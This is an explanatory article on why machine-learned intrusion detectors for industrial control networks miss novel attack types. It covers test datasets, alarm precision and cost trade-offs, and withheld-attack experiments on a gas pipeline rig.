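# Why learned intrusion detectors miss novel attacks in industrial control networks

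## Industrial control networks and how learned detectors work

An industrial control system (ICS) is the set of computers, controllers, sensors and actuators that runs a physical process such as treating water, generating power or making chemicals. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classes these systems as a kind of operational technology, which it defines as programmable systems that interact with the physical environment. Many ICS devices date from when plants kept their networks apart from the internet, and have little built-in protection. Owners have since connected the networks but seldom replace the devices, because they are expensive and last for decades.

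An intrusion detection system adds protection without changing those devices. It monitors the plant's network traffic and raises an alarm when something looks like an attack. A learned detector derives its criteria for raising an alarm from recorded data, while older systems use rules written by engineers. Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022) note in *A False Sense of Security* that learned detectors reach detection rates above 99% in the literature, but that most of these tests used the same types of attack for training and evaluation.

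### One tank and its control loop

*A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* (Goh, Adepu and colleagues, 2017) names the usual parts of the control loop for the raw water tank in SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a small working treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD). A sensor called LIT-101 measures the water level and reports it to a programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer that runs the same program over and over. When the level is low, the controller opens the valve MV-101 to let raw water in. The pump P-101 moves water on to the next stage. The sensor then measures the new level, and the cycle repeats.

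The layer above the controllers is called supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA). Operators monitor the plant there on a screen called the human-machine interface. A supervisory computer polls the controllers and, according to SUTD's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* page, can override their programs. A database called the historian stores the readings.

A detector can monitor this loop through network traffic or process data. Network traffic consists of the messages between devices. For each message, Goh and colleagues logged the time, the source and destination addresses, the protocol, a function code (such as read or write), the name of the sensor or actuator, and the value sent. Process data are the sensor readings and actuator states, laid out as a table with one row per second and one column per device. A row might show a level of 650 mm, an open valve, and a pump that is off.

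The two overlap, since the level is sent inside a message, but many traffic detectors ignore message contents. Umer and Jilani (2022), in *Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, found detectors that use bits per packet or connections per second. Barbosa, Sadre and Pras (2016), in *Exploiting traffic periodicity in industrial control networks*, acknowledge that their model captures how often the supervisory computer checks a tank's level, but not the level itself. In one attack on SWaT, the controller received a false, constant level reading for 12 minutes, and the tank took nearly two hours to settle. A detector that uses only message timing may have very little evidence of such an attack.

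### Why regular traffic looked promising

Control networks are easier to model than office networks because their traffic is mostly machines sending each other the same queries, while people use office networks unpredictably. Goldenberg and Wool (2013), in *Accurate modeling of Modbus/TCP for intrusion detection in SCADA systems*, recorded traffic on the network that controls Tel Aviv University's power supply. The network used Modbus, a common protocol in which a central computer sends queries and controllers respond. One controller received the same three queries, and returned three responses, every 30 milliseconds for hours.

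The detector uses a finite automaton built from about 100 messages per controller. The automaton is in effect a list of the expected messages and what should follow each one, and the detector treats any message out of place as an anomaly. On five of the seven controllers, the automaton matched the traffic perfectly, with no false alarms in 111 hours. The detector also flagged the irregular messages that technicians caused while troubleshooting.

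Traffic at other sites was less regular. Barbosa and colleagues studied three networks, at two water treatment facilities and one electricity and gas utility. On the Modbus network, 23 of 24 message streams were periodic, compared with only 24 of 43 on the two networks that used a richer protocol, the Manufacturing Message Specification. Some periodic streams also changed later. Two of these carried clock settings that were sent hourly and daily, a pattern no detector could learn from the 30 minutes of training data.

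Caselli, Zambon and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling Message Sequences for Intrusion Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, found that Modbus traffic at a water treatment plant was periodic only after they filtered out random delays. They judged that Goldenberg and Wool's method would have raised many false alarms there. Control traffic is regular, then, but how regular depends on the site, and the Tel Aviv network was probably a favourable case.

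A second weakness of using regular traffic as a basis for detection is that an attack need not contain any unusual messages. Caselli and colleagues use the term "sequence attacks" for individually legal messages whose order or timing brings equipment or the process into a dangerous state. Opening a valve, for example, is routine, but whether it is safe depends on what the rest of the plant is doing. Havlena, Matoušek and colleagues (2023), in *Accurate Automata-Based Detection of Cyber Threats in Smart Grid Communication*, point to severe real attacks in which malware posed as a legitimate control process and communicated in valid messages.

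### Signature rules, supervised detectors and normal-only detectors

A signature rule describes a known attack, such as a particular series of packets, and the system raises an alarm when traffic matches the rule. Umer and Jilani say this approach produces few false alarms. But it misses any attack that has no rule, and rules are hard to write for attacks that consist of ordinary messages.

A supervised detector learns from examples labelled as normal or attack. Engineers don't have to write rules for it, but it needs recorded attacks, and plants have few of them. *System-Aware Contextual Digital Twin for ICS Anomaly Diagnosis* (Woo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes labelled attack data as extremely scarce and soon out of date. *Two-phase Dual COPOD Method for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control System* (Aboah Boateng and Bruce, 2023) argues that a supervised detector would need examples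 of every possible attack, which nobody can supply.

Even a supervised detector could, in principle, flag an attack it had never met, if it had learned what normal operation looks like. If it had learned only the marks of its training attacks, it would miss new ones, because it would amount to a set of signature rules learned from data instead of written by hand. Kus and colleagues stress that it is difficult to tell from the model itself which it has learned, so finding out takes an experiment.

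A normal-only detector trains on normal operation alone and flags departures from it. It sees no attacks in training, so its training doesn't favour any attack type over another. But normal operation is hard to define. Engineers could write a description by hand from the plant's documents, but documents can be wrong. Umer and Jilani cite a water tank whose specification and control program both gave an upper limit of 1,100 litres, while its sensor data showed a limit of 900 in practice. A detector that learns from data avoids that error, but it relies on its training recording to represent normal operation accurately, and Aboah Boateng and Bruce warn that noisy sensors can distort the recording. Kus and colleagues report that in published tests, normal-only detectors generally detect fewer attacks and raise more false alarms than supervised ones.

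### From a reading to an alarm

Every learned detector computes features from a sample, uses a model to turn them into a score, and compares the score with a threshold. For example, Woo and colleagues' normal-only detector cuts each sensor's record into short windows and computes 13 features per window, including the average, the spread and the slope. It then groups the normal windows by the state of the valves and pumps, and stores the typical value and typical spread of every feature in each group. To score a new window, it divides each feature's distance from its typical value by its typical spread, then squares and sums the results. The threshold also comes from the training data, for example the score that 99.9% of normal windows stay below.

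With two features and invented numbers the arithmetic is short. Suppose the valve is shut and the pump is running. In normal windows of this kind the average level is 650 mm with a spread of 100, and the level changes by −0.5 mm per second with a spread of 0.1. In a new window the average level is 700 mm and the level rises by 0.2 mm per second:

score = ((700 − 650) / 100)² + ((0.2 + 0.5) / 0.1)² = 0.25 + 49 = 49.25

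If the threshold is 20, the detector raises an alarm. The same rise would be normal with the valve open and the pump off. A detector whose only feature was the average level would have scored this window at 0.25 and raised no alarm, however good its model.

Most of the published detectors use one of a handful of models:

- A random forest builds many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, and lets them vote.
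- A support vector machine treats samples as points in space and places a boundary between attack and normal, or, in its one-class form, around the normal points alone.
- A recurrent network reads a series step by step while keeping a memory of earlier steps, so it can predict the next reading and use its error as the score.
- An autoencoder compresses the features and rebuilds them, and its score is the rebuilding error, which tends to be small for samples like those in training.
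- Principal component analysis finds the few combinations of variables that account for most of the variation in normal data, and scores a sample by how far it lies from them.

### Counting right and wrong alarms

Researchers test a detector by running it on labelled samples held back from training and counting four outcomes. The counts below are invented.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
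| Attack samples | 600 true positives | 400 false negatives | 1,000 |
| Normal samples | 90 false positives | 8,910 true negatives | 9,000 |

Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of attack samples that the detector flags: 600 / 1,000 = 60%. Precision is the share of flagged samples that are attacks: 600 / 690 = 87%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 / (1/precision + 1/recall), here 0.71. The false-positive rate is the share of normal samples that the detector flags: 90 / 9,000 = 1%. Unlike recall and the false-positive rate, precision depends on how common attacks are in the test, and it falls as they become rarer. Engineers who study equipment faults use other terms for the same quantities. *Nonlinear Principal Component Analysis with Random Bernoulli Features for Process Monitoring* (2025), for example, uses "fault detection rate" for recall, with faults in place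 of attacks, and "false alarm rate" for the false-positive rate.

All of these figures change with the threshold, except AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate. AUC is the probability that a random attack sample gets a higher score than a random normal one. If three attack samples score 9, 6 and 2 and three normal samples score 5, 3 and 1, the attack sample scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.78. Random scoring would give an AUC of about 0.5. However, a plant's operators have to pick one threshold, and a detector with a respectable AUC can still have poor recall at any false-positive rate they would tolerate. Some researchers therefore set a maximum false-positive rate, called a false-alarm budget, before they measure detection.

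A sample is usually one second of data or one message, which makes recall easy to misread. The 60% above might mean that the detector caught part of every attack, or that it caught all of one long attack and missed several short ones.

How researchers choose the test samples matters as much as the metric. Kus and colleagues describe the common practice of splitting a recording at random, with, for example, 80% for training and 20% for testing. In cross-validation, researchers repeat the training and testing until each part of the recording has served once as the test set. The detector has not trained on the test samples themselves, but it has usually trained on others of the same attack type, often from the same few minutes.

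### The public test plants and the simulator

Few operators publish data recorded from their plants, and even fewer publish data that includes attacks. Researchers therefore use the same few datasets, which come from purpose-built test rigs and one simulator.

The **SWaT** plant treats about 19 litres of water a minute in six stages. Goh and colleagues ran it for 11 days in December 2015, seven without attacks and four with them, and recorded 51 sensors and actuators once a second, for 946,722 samples. They report 36 attacks, 26 of which each targeted a single point in the plant, while SUTD's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* dataset page gives 41. Unintended patterns had made attacks easy to pick out in earlier recordings from Mississippi State University, including one of a gas pipeline rig, and Goh and colleagues wanted a more realistic alternative.

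**WADI** (Water Distribution) is next to SWaT and can take its treated water. The testbed has two raw water tanks, two elevated reservoirs and six consumer tanks, according to SUTD's *Water Distribution (WaDi)* testbed page. The main recording covers 14 normal days and two days with 15 attacks, on 123 sensors and actuators. A new version released in 2019 leaves out the periods when the plant was unstable, according to SUTD's *Water Distribution (WaDi)* dataset page.

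**HAI** comes from South Korea. In *HAI 1.0*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2020) connected a boiler, a turbine and a water treatment rig through a hardware-in-the-loop simulator, a computer that exchanges live signals with real equipment. The simulator imitates a power station. Yun (2021), one of the builders, explained that it was meant to make the three rigs' signals depend more strongly on one another, not to be a precise simulation. *Anomaly Detection for Real-World Cyber-Physical Security using Quantum Hybrid Support Vector Machines* (2024) reports that HAI 20.07 has 59 variables, recorded once a second, and 38 attacks.

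**The Tennessee Eastman process** is a software simulation. Downs and Vogel proposed it in 1993 as a realistic model of a chemical plant that turns four gases into two liquid products. It has 41 measurements and 12 variables that the controllers can adjust. One of the 12 stays constant, which is probably why many studies count 52 variables instead of 53. The simulator comes with 20 disturbances, such as a sudden change in the composition of the feed, according to *Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes* (2025). These disturbances are faults, so researchers who want attacks have to add their own.

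### Three meanings of "new"

Researchers who write that a detector fails on new data may have any of three situations in mind, and each has its own remedy.

From here on, a "novel attack" means an attack of a type absent from the detector's training data. The plant is the one the detector trained on, and it runs as before. The main danger with a supervised detector is that it misses the attack, while a normal-only detector should in theory be unaffected by whether the attack type is new.

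The network or plant may be new to the detector. Ortiz, Cardenas and Wool, in *SCADA World*, compared control networks from different parts of one power grid, from generation to the final consumer, and found that they differed in behaviour and configuration. Plants can also differ in their number of data channels. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) compares the Tennessee Eastman simulator, which has 53 channels, with a real sodium test loop, which has 143. A model built for 53 inputs cannot run on 143 without retraining. A good score on one plant may therefore show only that the method can be retrained for another, not that the trained detector would work there.

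Normal behaviour may also be new to the detector, even when the plant is unchanged and no attacker is present. Markman, Wool and Cardenas (2018) found in *Temporal Phase Shifts in SCADA Networks* that traffic often runs in phases, each with its own pattern, and switches sharply between them. Earlier models of normal traffic handled this badly. Production schedules have a similar effect. The Tennessee Eastman plant can make its two products in equal amounts or in a ratio of nine to one, and *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) reports that flows, pressures and temperatures differ between these modes. The first result of such changes is usually a false alarm. Detectors trained only on normal data are the most prone to these alarms because they look only for departures from that data. An operator who raises the threshold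 to stop the alarms will also miss more attacks.

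## What probability and cost theory predict

Some failures of learned detectors are predictable before testing, based on how classifiers learn, how rare attacks are and how serious each kind of mistake is.

### Learning from past examples

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson wrote the best-known critique of learned intrusion detection, *Outside the Closed World* (2010), with ordinary computer networks in mind. They argued that machine learning is good at finding things similar to what it has seen, whereas intrusion detection often requires finding things that are not. A spam filter trains on many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, and new spam mostly resembles old spam, but a detector looking for novel attacks has no examples of them to train on. The "closed world" in the title refers to the assumption that anything unlike the known examples of one class must belong to the other.

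In a hypothetical water tank, normal level readings lie between 500 and 800 mm, and every attack in a supervised detector's training data pushed the reading above 900 mm. A rule that flags readings above 850 mm makes no mistakes on this data, and neither does a rule that also flags readings below 450 mm. Training therefore gives no reason to prefer either rule, but only the second would flag a novel attack that produces a reading of 200 mm. Cross-validation would not reveal the difference, since both rules would score 100%.

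A normal-only detector avoids this problem, but it may flag an unfamiliar product or maintenance routine as readily as an attack. Markman and colleagues cite what Sommer and Paxson called the semantic gap, meaning that a detector can detect an abnormal event without helping the operator tell whether it is an attack. Markman and colleagues' own detector does not distinguish malicious events from faults.

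Cheung, Dutertre and colleagues (2006), in *Using Model-based Intrusion Detection for SCADA Networks*, had already suggested why control networks might escape the problem. Their traffic is regular, and they tend to have a fixed layout and few applications and protocols, so a model of acceptable behaviour is more practical there and might catch unknown attacks. Kus and colleagues add that the messages are closely tied to the physical process, and that this link can expose even a small manipulation, such as a slight change in the water's acidity.

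This reply works only if normal operation is narrow enough for one recording to cover it, and if attacks fall outside it. Measurements from real plants give mixed support for the first condition. Markman and colleagues report an earlier finding that only 28% of the communication channels at a US water facility had clear cycles. They trained a more flexible model on the first half of a one-day recording from that facility. It accounted for at least 95% of the messages, but its accuracy declined as the day went on.

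Regularity also varies between industries. In *From Power to Water*, Ortiz, Rosso and colleagues (2024) compared traffic from a bulk power grid, a city's gas distribution network and a wastewater plant. The gas controllers mostly sent messages on a schedule, every minute or every ten minutes. The power grid used the same protocol, but its devices reported whenever a value changed, with no regular pattern. Ortiz and colleagues also warn that emulated power grid data tend to be simpler and more regular than real data, so a laboratory test could make the reply look stronger than it is.

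Attacks may not always fall outside normal operation. Sequence attacks are an obvious difficulty because each of their messages is legal on its own. Theory can't determine how often attacks fall outside normal operation, so answering that requires tests on attacks withheld from training.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Even if a detector has good recall, most of its alarms may be false. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) explains why with the example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who test positive far outnumber the 99% of sick people who do.

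The same reasoning gives a formula for precision. Suppose a detector scores N samples, of which a share p are attack samples. With recall R, it flags pRN attack samples. With a false-positive rate F, it also flags (1 − p)FN normal samples. Dividing the true alarms by all the alarms gives the precision, and N cancels out:

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

In the invented test in the previous section, 10% of the samples were attacks and the detector's precision was 87%. In a plant where one sample in 100,000 was an attack, the same detector's precision would be 0.06%, even if its recall stayed at 60% and its false-positive rate at 1%. A published precision or F1 score is therefore a poor guide to a detector's performance in a plant unless attacks are as common there as they were in the test.

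Axelsson imagined a small office network that produced a million log records a day, 20 of them from two intrusions. Even with perfect recall, the false-positive rate had to be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of the alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% were real. Recall mattered much less. Cutting it from 100% to 70% at the lower false-positive rate reduced precision only from 66% to 58%. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms is what limits an intrusion detector.

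To apply this to a plant, one has to know how often the detector makes a decision. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely uses one decision every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day. A false-positive rate of 0.1% then means about 3 false alarms a day, and 1% means about 29. The same percentages look very different at other speeds:

| Time between decisions | Decisions a day | False alarms a day at 0.1% | False alarms a day at 1% |
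|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 86,400 | 86 | 864 |
| 30 seconds | 2,880 | 3 | 29 |
| 10 minutes | 144 | 0.14 | 1.4 |

The differences between rows can arise within a single study. Blakely's recurrent network scores a window of readings at a time and produces about one-twentieth as many scores as a detector that scores each sample. At the same false-positive rate, it would raise far fewer false alarms. Yet *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of industrial datasets and how researchers use them, found that studies rarely report false alarms per unit of time.

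Now suppose, again with invented figures, that 10 samples a year are attack samples and recall is 90%. At one decision every 30 seconds, the detector makes 1,051,200 decisions a year. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it raises 9 true alarms and about 1,051 false ones, so precision is 9 / 1,060, or about 0.85%. With a false-positive rate of 1%, precision is about 0.09%.

Perfect recall would raise the share of alarms that are real from 0.85% to only 0.94%, while a tenfold cut in the false-positive rate would raise it to 7.9%. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could raise only nine false alarms a year, or about one for every 117,000 normal samples, which is close to the standard Axelsson set for the office network. A detector with high accuracy can still fall far short of that standard. The water facility that Markman and colleagues studied carried 795 packets a second, so a model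 that failed to explain 1% of them would leave about eight unexplained every second.

Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms a security officer will tolerate, so he turned to research on operators in power stations, paper mills, steel mills and large ships. That research suggested that most people would lose all faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. The share of false alarms in office networks is often much higher. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites a count by Yang and colleagues at a security operations centre, where analysts review alerts from a company's computers. The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% were true attacks. Another 49% were correct matches on activity with a legitimate business reason. In plants, maintenance and testing can also look as unusual as an attack.

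The formula's weakness is that it counts samples rather than incidents. One five-hour attack a year would supply 600 attack samples. At 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, precision would rise to about 34%, but operators would still face three false alarms a day and only one real incident a year. Counting samples can also exaggerate the burden, because a run of consecutive false positives may reach the control room as one alarm. Axelsson acknowledged the problem of choosing a unit and assumed that each intrusion affected ten records. Precision therefore depends on a somewhat arbitrary choice of unit, but with any sensible unit, false alarms will outnumber real incidents unless the false-positive rate is tiny.

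### When mistakes have different costs

Low precision does not by itself make a detector useless. A smoke alarm that is usually wrong may be worth having, since checking the kitchen is cheap and a fire is not. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies a standard rule for such cases. Let q be the probability that an alarm is real. Ignoring the alarm costs q × C_FN on average, where C_FN is the cost of a missed attack. Responding costs (1 − q) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a false alarm. Responding is cheaper when

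q > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, an analyst should respond to any alarm with more than a 9.1% chance of being real. The plant detector's alarms have a 0.85% chance, so they fall below this threshold. Responding to them would be worthwhile if a missed attack cost more than about 117 times as much as a false alarm, treating each attack sample as a separate attack. A ratio that high is plausible at a chemical plant.

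Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, used the same reasoning to choose between detectors and between settings of one detector. If someone responds to every alarm, and only mistakes cost anything, the expected cost of a decision is

(1 − p)F + C × p × (1 − R)

Here C is the cost of a missed attack divided by the cost of a false alarm, and the result is in units of the cost of one false alarm. The attack rate, 43 attacks in 660,000 network sessions, comes from a 1998 evaluation sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency. With C set at 500, the best setting for one detector had a false-positive rate of 0.015% and a recall of 72%. The cheapest policy would be to ignore every alarm if fewer than about one session in 15 million were an attack, and to treat every session as an attack if more than about one in 140 were.

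Ulvila and Gaffney use a different standard from Axelsson's. They object to judging detectors by a required false-positive rate or by AUC, because neither accounts for the cost of mistakes or the frequency of attacks. On their view, a detector that raises too many false alarms for one plant could be right for another.

### Two invented detectors

For a plant, it is easier to think in yearly totals:

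annual cost = false alarms × c + expected attacks × (1 − detection) × M

Let c be the cost of one false alarm, M the cost of one missed attack, and detection the share of whole attacks that the detector catches in time to prevent the damage. This differs from recall over samples. All numbers in the comparison below are invented. Both detectors output a decision every 30 seconds, and the plant's expected attack rate is one in ten years.

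| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 0.1% | 1% |
| False alarms a year | 1,051 | 10,512 |
| Attacks detected | 50% | 90% |
| Expected missed attacks a year | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Annual cost | 1,051c + 0.05M | 10,512c + 0.01M |

B raises about 9,461 more false alarms a year than A but misses 0.04 fewer attacks. It is cheaper only if 0.04M is greater than 9,461c, so a missed attack must cost more than about 236,500 false alarms. With one attack a year instead of one every ten years, the break-even point would fall to about 23,650 false alarms.

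The plant could also run no detector, at an annual cost of 0.1M. A is cheaper than that only if a missed attack costs more than about 21,000 false alarms. If each alarm takes $50 worth of an analyst's time, the cheapest choice is no detector when a missed attack would cost less than about $1.05 million, A when it would cost between that and $11.8 million, and B above that. A serious attack on a large plant might well cost more than $11.8 million, so B could be worth its 29 alarms a day.

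A detector that is good enough to advise an analyst may be nowhere near good enough to shut down a plant automatically. If each unnecessary stop costs $50,000, A is worth having only if a missed attack would cost more than about $1.05 billion, and B is the better choice only above $11.8 billion. Even these thresholds are too low, because a plant that stopped three times a day, let alone 29, could hardly operate.

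So far B has detected 90% of attacks. Suppose that figure came from a test on familiar attack types, and that B detects only 6% of novel attacks while A still detects half. The 6% is invented, but Kus and colleagues measured recall between 3.2% and 14.7% for some attack types that they withheld from training. If every attack is novel, the annual costs become:

A: 1,051c + 0.05M

B: 10,512c + 0.094M

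B now raises more false alarms and misses more attacks, so A costs less whatever the values of c and M, even if the estimated damage is very large.

Most plants presumably face a mix of familiar and novel attacks. If a quarter of them were novel, B would detect 69% overall, and a missed attack would have to cost as much as about 498,000 false alarms before B was cheaper, roughly twice the original figure. If more than about 48% were novel, B would detect fewer attacks than A and could never be the better choice. This assumes that A detects novel and familiar attacks equally well, which would need testing.

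### The missing costs and detection rates

The formulas are sound, but they need cost figures, and Ulvila and Gaffney observe that companies are reluctant to share theirs. The cost of a false alarm includes the responder's time and any disruption during the investigation. The cost of a missed attack includes damage and repairs, and for a critical system might include the consequences of shutting down a power grid. Survey figures can indicate a range, but Ulvila and Gaffney advise each organisation to analyse its own operations.

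Researchers usually have to assume the costs instead. *Decision-Focused Learning for Cyber-Physical Risk-Aware Power Grid Operations* (2026) penalizes missed attacks and false alarms separately, and in some configurations penalizes misses more heavily. This is reasonable for a power grid, but the choice of penalties helps determine which detector looks best.

*Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (2026) shows how the best time to decide can depend on a cost left out of the model. In this simulation, software decides whether an odd reading comes from wear, weather or an attack. The study recalculated the expected cost under 144 combinations of assumptions, including missed-attack costs from 20 to 600 units and false-escalation costs from 2 to 20. Waiting six hours before deciding had the lowest expected cost in 113 of them, but the model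 assigned no cost to the wait itself. If each hour of delay let an attack do extra damage worth more than roughly 0.4–0.8% of the missed-attack cost, deciding at once would be better.

The annual cost formula also treats false alarms and missed attacks as separate, but false alarms can cause missed attacks. Axelsson expected that if precision was low, security staff would learn to ignore alarms, including the real ones. If the analyst stops looking at B's 29 alarms a day, the 90% of attacks that B detects will go unnoticed too. A plant can hire more analysts to prevent this, but that raises the cost of each false alarm.

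Detection rates are just as uncertain, because they depend on which attacks the test includes. Ulvila and Gaffney note that one detector in the DARPA evaluation did substantially better against probing, in which an intruder explores a network, than against attempts to overload a service. A single detection rate averages over the mix of attacks the testers chose, which may differ from the mix a plant faces.

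The false-positive rate may not carry over to a plant either. Axelsson reports that in the DARPA evaluation, detection rates fell sharply on previously unknown attacks while false alarms did not increase. He suspected that false alarms stayed low because the testers had changed the attacks between training and testing but left the normal traffic the same. He could not check because US export restrictions prevented him from getting the data. Industrial researchers have public recordings with labelled attacks, so they can at least measure the detection rate on unseen attacks by removing one attack type from the training data and counting how much of it the detector still flags.

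## Experiments that withhold an attack type from training

Kus and colleagues ran this test on three supervised detectors that had scored well in earlier work. In the worst case they describe, recall on the withheld attacks fell from 97.8% to 2.2%.

### Why a random split hides the problem

A random split almost never leaves an attack type out of the training data. If each packet has an 80% chance of going into the training set, the chance that all ten packets of a rare attack type land in the test set is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Kus and colleagues accept random splits for tasks such as image classification but reject them for intrusion detection, because attackers keep changing their tools.

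Packets from the same attack also tend to resemble one another, so the test set may contain near-copies of the training data. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Campos, 2026) examined this problem in office-network data, where one password-guessing campaign can generate many similar connections. Campos reproduced published results with ordinary cross-validation, then held out whole campaigns, and found that random splits had substantially inflated the scores.

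Holding out a campaign is an easier test than withholding an attack type, because the training data may still include another campaign of the same type. Campos needed at least two campaigns of each class to train and test a detector that identifies the class of an attack. When a class had only one campaign, Campos merged it with similar attacks into a broader class or left it out.

### The gas pipeline experiment

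The data come from a small laboratory rig, which *Contrastive-KAN* (2025) describes as an airtight pipeline with a compressor, a pressure sensor and a relief valve. A controller uses these to regulate the air pressure. The rig's devices communicate over Modbus, and each row of the dataset is one message. The features include the pressure setpoint and the current pressure, according to *State Compression and Quantitative Assessment Model for Assessing Security Risks* (2021). Researchers have often used this dataset without withholding an attack type from training. *An Ensemble Deep Learning-based Cyber-Attack Detection in Industrial Control System* (2020), for example, used an 80/20 train-test split.

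The version that Kus and colleagues used has 274,628 packets, about 22% of which belong to attacks of 35 types in seven categories. The three detectors were a random forest, a support vector machine, and a recurrent network that processes each series forwards and backwards. All three came from one earlier publication. Their code was public, and other researchers had already reproduced their results.

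The main experiment used an "all-but-one" design. Kus and colleagues divided the data into five equal parts for cross-validation. They moved every instance of the withheld attack from the four training parts to the test set, then trained the detector on normal traffic and all the remaining attacks. They did this for each of the seven attack categories and each of the 35 attack types, which meant 210 training runs per detector.

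The "only-one" design reverses this by training the detector on normal traffic and a single attack category or type, and putting every other attack in the test set. If a detector trained only on attack X also flags attack Y, the two must share something that the detector can use. The results can therefore help explain why a detector in the main experiment recognised some attacks that were withheld from training and not others.

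### Recall on the missing attacks

| Category | What the attacks do | Types | Recall when the category was missing from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send crude false readings | 4 | 16 to 52 points lower than with training |
| 2 | Send more complex false readings | 7 | 55.8% (random forest), 39.6% (support vector machine) |
| 3 | Send false commands that change a device's state | 5 | 6.3% (recurrent network) |
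| 4 | Send false parameters, such as setpoints | 12 | 2.2% (random forest) |
| 5 | Misuse Modbus function codes | 3 | 100% (random forest), 99.9% (recurrent network), 54.1% (support vector machine) |
| 6 | Overload a device with invalid messages | 1 | Below 30% (random forest and recurrent network) |
| 7 | Scan for devices and their functions | 3 | 28.4% (support vector machine) |

With the full training set, the random forest detected 97.8% of category 4 and the recurrent network detected 90.3% of category 3. The range of 3.2% to 14.7% in the previous section comes from the abstract, which doesn't name the attacks or the detectors. The 2.2% figure is outside that range and applies to one detector with all 12 types of parameter attack missing from training at once. It is therefore safer to cite each result with its conditions than to treat either the range or the 2.2% figure as a general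 detection rate for novel attacks.

Removing a category usually had little effect on recall for the others. For example, the random forest detected 96.7% of the overload attacks when trained on all categories, 97.3% without category 2 and 95.0% without category 4. The recurrent network was less stable, and its recall on category 3 dropped by nearly 10 points without category 2.

Precision barely changed either. It rose slightly for the random forest and the support vector machine, and fell by at most 1.6 points for the recurrent network. Missing a whole attack type raises no false alarms, so someone who checked only precision would have seen almost no sign of the problem.

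An overall F1 score can also hide a detector's failure to catch withheld attacks. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports a test on office-network data with two attack families withheld. The detectors flagged none of the 159 attack samples, yet their weighted F1 stayed above 0.97 because weighted F1 averages over both classes in proportion to their size, and 99.9% of the test samples were normal. One detector had an AUC of 0.755 even though none of the attack samples scored high enough to raise an alarm. Only two of the 159 attack samples came from one of the families, so the test provides little evidence about that family, but it shows why recall on withheld attacks should be reported separately.

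### Overlap between attacks

The only-one experiment suggests that a detector caught a missing attack mostly when a similar attack remained in the training data. Categories 1 and 2 both involve false pressure readings. When Kus and colleagues trained the random forest on category 1 alone, it detected 55.0% of category 2. Training it on every category except 2 raised that only to 55.8%, so the other five categories apparently added almost nothing.

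The exception, category 5, has a similar explanation. Its attacks use Modbus function codes that never appear in normal operation, and so do the scans in category 7. After training on either category, the random forest and the recurrent network detected most or all of the other. The support vector machine detected less of the other, which would explain why it caught only 54.1% of category 5 when that category was withheld from training.

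Overlap also explains why, in category 4, removing one type of parameter attack at a time usually had little effect but removing all 12 made recall collapse. The only-one results show that these attacks mostly come in pairs that alter the same value, such as two attacks on the pressure setpoint. The detector could learn from the remaining attack if only one of a pair was removed, but attacks on other parameters were little help once both were gone.

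The human labels were a poor guide to this kind of similarity. The dataset describes three attacks in category 1 identically, as random false pressure values. When Kus and colleagues withheld them one at a time, all three detectors still caught two of them but did much worse on the third. The two easy attacks sent values far outside the normal range, such as 0 or 6.9 × 10³¹. The third mostly sent values within it, such as 7.52.

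A random forest trained on the in-range readings also detected many of the out-of-range ones, but training on out-of-range readings did not help it detect the in-range ones. This resembles the tank example in the previous section. A detector needs only a very loose upper limit to separate normal readings from 6.9 × 10³¹, and that limit cannot catch a false reading that would be normal at another moment.

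The support vector machine recognised 8 to 20 points more of the missing attacks in categories 3, 4 and 6 than the other two detectors did, but at least 9 points fewer in categories 1, 2, 5 and 7. Kus and colleagues suspect that detectors that model known attacks very accurately, such as the random forest, tend to overfit them. If so, the detector that scores best on known attacks could be worse than others at recognising some novel ones.

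### Did the detectors learn signatures?

Kus and colleagues conclude that the detectors learned signatures of their training attacks instead of normal operation. The match between 55.0% and 55.8% is good evidence for this. A detector that had learned what normal pressure readings look like should not have depended so heavily on which other false readings it was trained on.

In an apparent exception, all three detectors still flagged the device scan when it was the only attack withheld from training. Kus and colleagues take this as a sign that the detectors had learned some normal behaviour, since normal messages on this rig go to address 4 and the scan tries other addresses. But they also report that the scan shares an unusual function code with category 5, which was still in the training data, so the detectors may have responded to the code instead of the address. A test that withheld every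 attack with that code would help distinguish between these explanations.

"Signature" is also slightly too narrow a word, because these detectors generalised between different out-of-range values, whereas a hand-written signature for a reading of 0 would not catch a reading of 6.9 × 10³¹. The detectors seem to have learned only those limits of normal operation that their training attacks had crossed. A plant is therefore still exposed to an attack that departs from normal in some other way.

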